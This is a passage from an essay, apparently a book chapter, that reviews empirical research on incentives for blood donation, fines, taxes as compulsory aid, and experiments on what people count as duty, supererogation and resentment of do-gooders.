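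Fines were followed by less lateness in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The town began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and had stressed the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not the expense. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, and the town did all these things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. But the Haifa parents may have taken their fine as reassurance that nothing worse would follow, and the threat of exclusion removes that reassurance. In a 2020 online survey about the day-care case, people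 who imagined a fine also said that they would be late less often. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa, but they are consistent with the results from Asnières.

### Paying people to give blood

Sweden relies on unpaid blood donors, as Titmuss wanted, and does not allow blood centres to pay them. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, asked 262 non-donor students in Gothenburg to take the health examination that new donors need. They offered one group nothing, another 50 kronor (about $7), and a third a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity. In the three groups, 43, 33 and 44 per cent agreed, respectively, and the differences could have been due to chance.

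Among the women, 52, 30 and 53 per cent agreed, and those differences were statistically significant. About a third of the men agreed whatever the offer. Mellström and Johannesson explain the result with a theory that people do good partly to show that they are generous. Accepting cash makes their generosity less clear, and giving the cash to charity makes it clear again. But they had not set out to compare men and women, and groups of this size can easily produce such a pattern by chance. According to Niza and colleagues, larger studies did not find this pattern.

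Economists then turned to ordinary blood drives, where donors did not know they were being studied. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed 19 rewards offered in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. Donations rose with 18 of them, and rose more when the reward was worth more. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which had been among the most popular rewards in earlier surveys. None of the 15 rewards with safety data made the blood less safe.

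In the same year, Niza and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from randomised studies alone. They found seven studies, with 93,328 participants, and could pool five. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with a reward as without one, but the margin of error ran from 0.91 to 1.63, so the true effect could have been a small fall or a large rise. They took this as support for Titmuss's view that payment is inefficient. The range is too wide to show that, though it does count against any large crowding out. The rewards were also small, worth between $3 and $15. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports an Argentine trial in which only the more valuable rewards brought in more donors.

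A reward might still reduce donations after it ends. In Italy a paid day off raised yearly donations by 40 per cent, and Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that donors kept giving more often after they lost the right to the day off. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, offered lottery tickets to some of more than 10,000 previous donors. The tickets brought in more of the less motivated donors, and donations did not drop afterwards. These results count against the Soviet survey that Titmuss cited. The one exception comes from a trial with nearly 100,000 people, in which Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2011), in *Rewarding Altruism?*, found that donors who received a surprise reward were less likely to give again than donors who received none.

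Titmuss's worry about quality has held up better for medical tests than for other rewards. A donor who comes for a test has a reason to hide anything that would get him turned away. *Wellness testing in blood donation*, a 2026 paper on free health checks for donors, cites a Brazilian study in which people who gave blood to get an HIV test were less likely than regular volunteers to admit risky behaviour. The paper attributes the danger to how the reward works, and a reward such as a T-shirt gives donors little reason to lie.

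### Where motives spoil and where they don't

Crowding out appears when people answer hypothetical questions about payment, when students who know they are in a study get a small sum of cash, and when a small fine replaces an unspoken understanding. It mostly disappears when blood services give real donors a modest reward. Macis, one of the economists who reviewed the field trials, thinks donors worry more about their image when they know a researcher is watching. He also points out that most rewards in the field trials looked like thanks, and that donors usually got them for turning up, whether or not they could give blood.

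The rule about thanks may be too narrow, though, since plain cash also worked for vaccines. In Sweden, researchers offered some randomly chosen people about $24 for a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023) reports that the offer did not make people less likely to take later doses without payment, and did not reduce their trust or sense of civic duty. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, so getting one is less of a gift to others, and payment had less generosity to undermine.

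It is unclear how far these findings apply to larger sacrifices. *A fair exchange* (2023), which argues for paying kidney donors in England, casts doubt on whether small rewards for a routine donation can predict the effect of a large payment for a one-time operation. *An Even Fairer Exchange* (2025) adds an option to send the money to charity. Women in the Swedish study who had that option were as willing to give blood as those offered no payment.

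All these researchers offered people money or charged them for a lapse. None of them forced anybody to be generous, so their results are only indirect evidence about compulsion. The results do make one simple argument against compulsion look weak, because outside pressure evidently doesn't always destroy people's kindness. A law that required people to help a little more might not make them less kind.

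### Does preaching heavy duties lower giving?

Blame is also a kind of pressure, and many philosophers have assumed that too much of it backfires. Urmson thought ordinary people would lose respect for a code that demanded heroism. If so, telling people they must give away half their income might lead them to give less.

Sachs (2019), in *Demanding the demanding*, points out that this is a claim about how people behave and that nobody should be confident of it on the existing evidence. He tentatively proposes instead that people who accept a demanding moral theory come close to doing what it requires. His proposal leaves open how many people will accept the theory, which a preacher also needs to know.

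Suppose 100 people each earn £40,000 and give £100 a year to charity. If a speaker persuades 40 of them to give 1 per cent of their income instead, the group gives £22,000. A more demanding speaker asks for 10 per cent and persuades only five. If the other 95 keep giving £100, the group gives £29,500. If the demand annoys them so much that they stop giving, the group gives £20,000. The outcome depends on how the people who refuse react, and hardly anyone has measured that over the years a moral code would have to last. Sachs is right that the fear of backfiring is unproven, but his own theory is about people who accept the demand, such as the five in this example.

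Even a bad result would not settle whether the 95 owe a tenth, as Singer argued.

### Taxes as compulsory aid

Governments compel people to help strangers by taxing everyone who earns enough and spending part of the money on hospitals, pensions, food for poor families and aid to other countries. A person may legally ignore a beggar but can go to prison for persistently evading the taxes that help feed him.

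Much public spending can be explained as taxpayers buying services for themselves, since anyone may fall ill or lose a job. But taxes also fund care for people disabled from birth whose parents paid little tax, and vaccines for children abroad. In these cases, the state compels taxpayers to give to strangers.

Ruth's case shows why a tax works much better than compelling individuals to give. Even if she gives £30,000, she saves only 300 of the 900 refugees. A tax of £900 on each of the hundred possible donors, which is Murphy's fair share, would save them all. If collecting the tax used up 1% of the revenue, £910 each would be enough.

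The tax office needs to know only Ruth's income, which her employer can report. A court that enforced personal sacrifice would have to find out how many refugees she could have reached, how tired she was, and whether she gave up something that mattered to her. The legislature also fixes the tax in advance, so people can look up what they owe. It can do this without settling where a rich man's duty to a beggar should stop, a question Macaulay could not answer. Because everyone with the same income pays the same tax, Ruth doesn't have to cover the share of 99 others, and people who would gladly pay if the rest did can be sure that the rest will.

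The tax can feed the refugees even if the people who pay it don't care about them. Kant was right that force can't make anyone adopt an end, but that makes no difference here, because the state needs only Ruth's money. She can also earn the money in any job she likes, whereas a neighbour ordered into a burning house has to go in himself.

When the taxes that fund compulsory aid rise above some rate, people hide income, work less or move abroad. Compulsory aid may also replace some private giving. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found in 2011 that when American charities received government grants, their private donations fell by about three-quarters of the grant, almost entirely because they cut back on fundraising. The drop seems to reflect a change in what charities do more than a loss of generosity in donors. Titmuss saw no conflict between compulsory and voluntary help.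 He took British people's readiness to give blood as a sign that their tax-funded health service was a success.

States have sometimes compelled far more than money. Armies have conscripted millions of men and sent many of them to die, usually calling them up by age or by lot so that the burden fell on a whole class of people rather than on whoever was nearby. Governments can therefore organise and enforce terrible sacrifices when they think survival depends on it. They handle burning houses in a better way, by taxing every household a little and paying people who are willing to go in.

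## Experiments on what people expect, praise and resent, 1992 to 2026

Philosophers who argue about the limits of duty rely heavily on what people believe they owe. Urmson thought it obvious that a soldier has no duty to jump on a grenade to save others, and critics of act consequentialism assume that nearly everyone would find it outrageous to tell Harriet Tubman she should have done more. Psychologists and a few philosophers have tested such claims with questionnaires and games played for real money.

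### Good acts that people call optional

In 1992, the psychologist Peter Kahn found that children think kindness beyond duty deserves more praise than kindness people owe. In *Going beyond the call of duty* (2021), Singhal asked 98 adults online to name one duty and one good act that nobody has to do. Common answers were paying taxes for the duty and volunteering in the community for the optional act. Some people counted giving a friend a birthday present as a duty, while others thought it went beyond duty.

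The participants rated their examples from 1 to 5 and found the optional acts more praiseworthy. But they thought both kinds of act required the same sacrifice, 2.43 on average. This counts against Rawls's explanation that some good acts are optional because they demand too much. It doesn't refute him, because people asked for an example are more likely to think of volunteering for an afternoon than of rescuing someone from a burning house. But it suggests that great sacrifice is a small part of what people ordinarily mean by going beyond duty.

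Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, gave 150 Americans a similar task and got these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Duties | Acts beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| How likely I would be to do it | 6.52 | 5.11 |
| Whether people should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Praise for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |

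The participants thought that people should do the acts beyond duty, but they held this view less strongly than they did for duties. This fits Elizabeth Harman's distinction between "should" and "must". The participants also assigned some blame for leaving these acts undone, so they did not separate duty from conduct beyond duty as sharply as Urmson did. Some of the reported blame may come from the scale, since people who think an omission deserves no blame can easily tick 2 or 3 instead of 1.

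People also infer what is normal from what others praise. Anderson and colleagues described a foreign country to 1,202 people, who didn't know how its inhabitants usually behaved. In this and three further studies, participants took praise as a sign that an act was less common and less required. They also judged that someone would be less likely to do an act that others had praised, although a separate group of 100 people thought that praise in general encourages people to repeat what they did. These results support Urmson's recommendation of praise and encouragement for conduct beyond basic duty, but they also suggest a risk in praising people for doing their duty. If a town gives a man a medal for phoning the fire brigade, newcomers may conclude that most people there wouldn't have phoned.

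People also seem to recognise acts that are bad but not forbidden. Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya's *Within your rights* reports four experiments with 1,438 people. One experiment described a plane passenger who won't change seats so that newlyweds can sit together, and a man who mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours. Its 311 participants rated such acts, on average, about 36 on a scale from bad (0) to good (100) and about 62 on a scale from impermissible (0) to permissible (100). In the later experiments, judgements about the person's rights predicted whether participants called an act permissible, and judgements about his character predicted whether they called it wrong. Both averages are fairly near the middle, so people were not very sure. But the pattern is a problem for Mill's link between wrongness and deserved punishment, because some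 people seem to use "wrong" for conduct that is merely mean.

### Cousins, strangers and lepers

The duties people name mostly benefit those close to them. When Anderson and colleagues' participants mentioned who would benefit from a duty, they named a close relative or someone similar in 87 per cent of cases. For acts beyond duty, they named a stranger or people in general in 68 per cent of cases.

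McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, tested how family ties affect people's opinion of helpers. In one story, John helps a new neighbour move her furniture in. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. The 209 Americans in the first study thought slightly better of him for helping the stranger, rating his moral goodness 6.27 out of 7, against 6.07 for helping the cousin. But when both women were moving in and John could help only one, they thought worse of him for choosing the stranger, rating him 4.91, against 5.35 for choosing the cousin. In another study, participants preferred a man who helped a stranger instead of his cousin to one who stayed in and played video games instead of helping his cousin.

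People therefore give less credit for help they think the helper owed, and they take credit away from a helper, even a saintly one, who neglects such a duty to do something more impressive. *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations* (McManus, Mason and Young, 2021) opens with a man who devoted his life to caring for lepers and wrote to his sick wife that he could not leave them to be with her. Even Singer spent more on his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, than his own arguments allowed, and remarked that "it is different when it's your mother".

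In the 2020 studies, participants said how far John had fulfilled an obligation only after they knew what he had done, so their opinion of him could have influenced their view of what he owed. In 2021 McManus and colleagues asked about obligations first. Across two experiments, the 1,310 participants thought that people owe most to siblings, less to cousins and least to strangers. These judgements were tied more strongly to how much contact and affection participants assumed between relatives than to how closely related they were.

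This partiality also has limits. In the last of the 2020 studies, some helpers had roles that call for impartiality, such as a professor with new students. Participants thought better of these helpers if they helped a stranger instead of a relative. People apparently accept that a role can change what someone owes, as it does for firefighters.

### Obliged but unable

Aquinas and Urmson thought that rules must ask only what ordinary people can manage. Many philosophers hold a stricter principle about individuals, that nobody has a duty to do what he can't do. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested in eight experiments whether ordinary people accept this principle.

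In their first experiment, 80 Americans read about Walter, who promises to pick Brown up from the airport. The story says that he is then unable to go, because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. Participants chose one of four statements about whether Walter was obliged to pick Brown up and whether he was able to. 80 per cent said that he was obliged but unable after the accident, and 88 per cent said so when he was depressed. They hardly blamed the injured Walter, giving him 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, but gave the depressed Walter 4.49, probably because only a third of participants believed that he was literally unable to go. In another story, a playground worker sees broken glass where children play barefoot, but his legs are suddenly paralysed. Nearly everyone said that he still ought to pick it up, but they blamed him little.

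These results count against the stricter principle as a description of what people think, but they count less against the argument from ordinary capacity. Nearly everyone can keep a promise to drive to an airport, so a rule requiring it passes Aquinas's test even though an accident stops one man. To challenge Urmson, an experiment would have to ask about an act that hardly anyone could bring themselves to do, such as jumping on a grenade. Walter had also taken on his duty by making a promise, and the playground worker by taking a job, before they became unable to carry out those duties. Some participants may have meant only that Walter still owed Brown something, such as an apology or a taxi.

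The results for blame are more favourable to Urmson, who was mainly concerned with which rules to enforce by blame. Participants did excuse people from blame when they could not comply, and would probably also excuse the neighbour who freezes in terror and can't dial.

### Do people think morality asks too much?

The demandingness objection assumes that most people reject extreme demands. Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, tested this on 1,001 Germans, chosen to match the adult population in sex, age and education. Each participant read eight stories, in versions that made helping more or less of a sacrifice. In one, a freezing homeless man asks for money for a warm jacket, and you have no cash but could give him your jacket. In the easy version, your jacket cost €30 and means little to you. In the hard version, it cost €180 and has been your favourite for years.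 Participants said what they would do, what was the thing to do overall, and what morality demanded.

The harder the sacrifice, the more people thought they had better reason to refuse it. But even in the hardest versions, fewer than 55 per cent thought so, and Tanyi and Bruder had already left out two stories in which hardly anyone favoured refusing. Fewer than 29 per cent both thought they had better reason to refuse and denied that morality demanded the sacrifice, the combination the objection requires.

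This weakens the objection less than it seems to, because participants had only two answers to choose from, such as keeping the jacket or giving it away. They had no option for acts that are admirable but not required, the category that critics say consequentialism ignores. Someone who put giving the jacket away in that category may well have chosen it anyway when asked what morality demanded. Participants also considered only single sacrifices, whereas act consequentialism would go on to require giving up the shoes, the savings and the free weekends.

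In *Overdemanding Consequentialism?* (Bruder and Tanyi, 2014), 357 people, mostly students, divided €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out with real money. Some had first listed what they could buy with the money and believed they had earned it by guessing the number of dots in a picture. These participants intended to keep €67.50 on average and thought it reasonable to keep a little under €60. Yet participants as a whole thought morality allowed them to keep only about €26.

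Many of them apparently believed that morality required more than they had good reason to give, which is close to Naegeli's idea of an extramoral limit. The experiment gives little support to philosophers who say that ordinary people find utilitarianism too strict *as a theory of morality*. However, €100 that someone has just won is much easier to give up than most of a salary.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, asked 215 Americans how likely they would be to help in everyday situations, such as when a shopper can't reach a tin of tomato paste. Participants knew that they could help and would stay anonymous if they didn't. They were willing to help in 72 per cent of cases. Their answers depended on how much good the help would do, how burdensome it would be, and how inclined each person was to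 help in general. People thus weigh roughly the factors in Scheffler's formula, but the study concerned what they would do, and people are often willing to do things they don't consider duties.

### When generosity is unwelcome

Doing much more good often brings little extra credit. According to Singhal, the psychologists Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley found that observers thought no better of people who gave more than the expected amount to charity than of people who gave just that amount, and a later study in seven countries found the same. In *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020) asked people in Sweden and the United States about helpers in ten short stories. Raising the amount of help, usually fivefold, barely changed their opinions. They cared more about whether a helper felt for the people he helped, had mixed motives,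 or gave something up. In one story, a doctor volunteering in the poor districts of Rio de Janeiro either shares the hardship there or lives in luxury after work.

This may not conflict with the finding that acts beyond duty earn more praise, because Anderson and colleagues asked how much praise an act deserved, while Klein and Epley and the Swedish researchers asked what kind of person the helper was. A small gift may be enough to convince people that someone is kind, and a bigger one then adds little. If so, a donor who wants a good reputation has little reason to give as much as Ruth does.

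Unusual goodness can also annoy people. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students to write three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students rated vegetarians only slightly more moral than meat eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap about nine times as large. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the words.

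To test whether expecting to be judged causes the hostility, Minson and Monin asked 255 other students to rate vegetarians and to consider how vegetarians would judge them, in random order. Students who considered the judgement first rated vegetarians less favourably, though the difference was small, at 0.17 on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less enthusiastic about eating meat, so an implied reproach may have some effect even on people who resent it.

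An experiment that Monin published with two colleagues in 2008 shows more directly that the resentment depends on what people have done themselves. Participants saw another student's response to a burglary case in which the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. The student had either accused that suspect or refused to choose, calling the task offensive. Participants who only watched preferred the student who refused, but those who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked that student.

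People also object to members of their own group who give too much. *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group* (Parks and Stone, 2010) reports four studies in which participants wanted to throw out members who contributed a lot to a shared resource and took little from it, as well as members who abused it. Some thought the generous person set an undesirable standard, and others saw them as a rule breaker. Participants often explained that "the person is making me look bad", according to WSU News, from Parks's university.

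Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter observed harsher behavior in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). They had 1,120 students in 16 participant groups, most of them in different countries, play the same game for money. Four players each got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project, which paid each of the four 0.4 tokens for every token put in. If everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one player kept his 20 while the others contributed everything, he got 44 and they got 24. After each round, players could anonymously spend a token to take three away from another player.

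In every city some players punished those who gave less than they did. But in some places, including Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, players also often punished people who had given as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. Where it was common, groups contributed less on average, and in some cities it cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Students in the most cooperative city contributed 90 per cent of their tokens on average, and those in the least cooperative 29 per cent. Revenge explains part of the punishment of high contributors. Players punished in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, presumably guessing that these were the people responsible.

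The high contributors in this game were not acting as saints but doing their share of something that would benefit everyone if all did the same. The experiment therefore concerns resentment of people who enforce ordinary duties more than resentment of great generosity. It also shows a risk in relying on other people's opinion as a sanction, as Mill wanted to, because people can use the same punishment against those who behave well.

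### Does resentment keep duties small?

Resentment may help explain why groups don't demand saintliness. Mill expected people to treat a virtue as a duty once it became common. A group that expels its most generous member, or mocks her until she stops, keeps her habits from spreading, so the standard doesn't rise. Some participants in Parks and Stone's studies gave almost exactly this reason.

But resentment can't be the main reason societies seldom demand saintly conduct. Governments collect taxes that people resent, and parents make resentful children share their toys. Cory Booker's rescue of someone from a burning house made almost nobody look bad, because few people have faced that choice, yet hardly anyone would say he was obliged to go in. People admire him and excuse themselves from doing the same, without needing to disparage him.

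The meat eaters seem to have minded feeling accused. If someone gives up meat on principle, it is natural to infer that he thinks everyone should. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who gave a reason of principle than from one who talked about consequences, and thought less of the first. By the same logic, a rescuer who insists that he only did his duty could sound more accusing than one who says that he chose to help. Most rescuers who talk this way don't sound accusing, because they don't blame anyone else. Urmson's volunteer doctor also avoids accusing others by holding only himself to his standard, though his position is philosophically puzzling.

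### From what people think to what is right

Most of these studies asked about imaginary cases, and people tend to flatter themselves when they say what they would do. Even in Bruder and Tanyi's experiment with money, participants planned to keep about €8 more than they thought reasonable. Several customers in the Essen bank lobby walked around a dying man, though most people who read about such a case would surely say they would have phoned for help.

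The samples were also narrow. Apart from the German survey, they were mainly students and Americans paid small sums to fill in questionnaires online. Herrmann and colleagues found large differences between cities even among students of similar age and class, so a result from Boston may not hold in Muscat. Singhal also cites a Japanese study in which people thought less of extreme generosity than of moderate kindness.

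A questionnaire may not capture the judgements that philosophers appeal to. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* lists seven marks of a moral intuition, including spontaneity and stability. When people answer a question they have never thought about, their answers may have neither mark and may change with the wording.

Bruder and Tanyi argue that numbers still matter, because an intuition is more likely to be right when more people share it. That is reasonable if people make their mistakes independently, but much less so if they share a bias, as Fritts and Miller suspect they do. In Maryland in 1850, most white people would probably have said that Tubman did wrong by helping people escape from slavery, but an accurate poll showing this would have been very poor evidence that she did.
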